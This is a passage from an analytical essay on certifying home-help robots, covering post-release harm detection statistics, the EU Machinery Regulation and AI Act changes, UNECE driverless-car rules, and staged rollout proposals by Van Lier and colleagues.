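Taken literally, the rule about irreversible harm would forbid almost every useful robot. Any machine strong enough to open a door could break an old person's hip, and many older people never fully recover from that. Playgrounds can also kill children, but Van Lier and colleagues would presumably still allow them, so the rule needs a threshold, which they don't give. The rule works better as a reason to limit harm by physical means, such as a weaker motor, than as a test that a robot either passes or fails.

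Revising the assessment protects later residents but not those already hurt. Suppose a fault causes an irreversible injury once in every 1,000 robot-years of use, and the makers need ten reports to recognise it and three months to repair it. With a million robots in use, the reports arrive within four days, but about 250 more residents get hurt during the repair unless the makers withdraw the robots. With 1,000 robots, only one resident a year gets hurt, but the makers need ten years to recognise the fault.

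Some harms produce no reports. A resident who no longer walks to the kitchen may slowly lose the ability to walk, and the family will probably blame old age. Suppose 30% of residents would lose it within two years anyway, and the robot raises this to 33%. Researchers would need to follow about 3,800 residents with robots and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the company had meanwhile sold a million robots, 30,000 more people would have lost the ability to walk. So a promise to revise the assessment means little unless the makers decide before release which slow harms to measure.

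### What the law asks for in late 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, starts to apply on 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and then remove or reduce them. If the machine's behaviour can keep evolving, they must do the same for any hazards from that evolution that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. The machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. A lost network connection must not create a hazard, which would be a hard rule to meet for a robot whose fallback is to call for help.

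If a safety function relies on machine learning and can evolve, the regulation requires an outside body to assess it before sale, but does not require mathematical proof. The machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year in case the authorities ask for it. The regulation excludes many household appliances for domestic use, so a home-help robot that counted as one would fall under other product laws.

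Stronger duties after release will apply later. A European Union law of 8 July 2026 removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies high-risk rules directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring products in use and reporting serious incidents, as well as its rule that residual risk be acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues observe that the Act doesn't fully settle how to judge whether residual risk is acceptable.

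Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change on behalf of Europe's trade unions in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a worker and leaves no record of why. They fear that workers will lack AI-specific protection until 2028. However, the same law delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products until August 2028, so the rules for machinery will arrive no later than those if the Commission meets its deadline. Their argument about content is stronger, because nobody yet knows how much of each safeguard will be kept in the transfer.

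The rules for driverless cars rely more on monitoring. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety case, show that their tests and simulations are credible, and keep monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use. A meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts relied more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits unforeseen situations, which a fixed test cannot include, but it gives regulators the harder job of judging whether the argument in a safety case is good. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules the start of an evolving framework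 and not a definitive validation of the technology.

### Certifying robots in stages

Regulators can approve a robot for some uses before others. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing an autonomous system into three layers and certifying each by methods that suit it. The first layer handles quick reactions, the second follows rules, and the third applies principles to decide when to override a rule. In the home-help robot, the first might handle braking, the second calling out at doors, and the third entering without permission when someone may be hurt.

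Van Lier and colleagues divide the process by time and place instead. They treat the introduction of robots as a social experiment that people can adjust or stop, with four stages:

1. Developers test what the robot can do and make its appearance match. For example, they remove eyes that cannot see.
2. Experts decide where it may work and under what conditions.
3. The robot works in an organisation such as a hospital, where several people oversee it and rule out unwanted behaviour that it learns.
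4. Private customers may use it, but it may learn only the kinds of behaviour approved in the third stage.

They suggest licences for some owners, insurance, and a team that can remove a faulty robot from a home, much as the authorities can take away a dangerous dog. They leave open who would oversee the stages and which laws would enforce them.

A good record in one stage justifies only limited growth in the next. If 100 robots work for a year without a serious injury, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that the rate is below three injuries per 100 robots a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots could injure 30 people in the following year, and a fleet of 200 could injure six. But if the makers only doubled the fleet each year, they would need 14 years to reach a million homes. They could grow faster if they had other strong evidence of safety, or if they could reliably notice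 the first injury and stop.

Starting in organisations may also hide a danger to people who live alone. In a care home, staff walk the corridors at night. If a robot turns back at a closed door and misses a resident who has fallen, someone will probably find the resident within hours, and the robot may finish the stage with an excellent record. The makers could look for this problem by counting how often staff do something the robot left undone. They could also begin private use in homes with another adult and keep the same count there.
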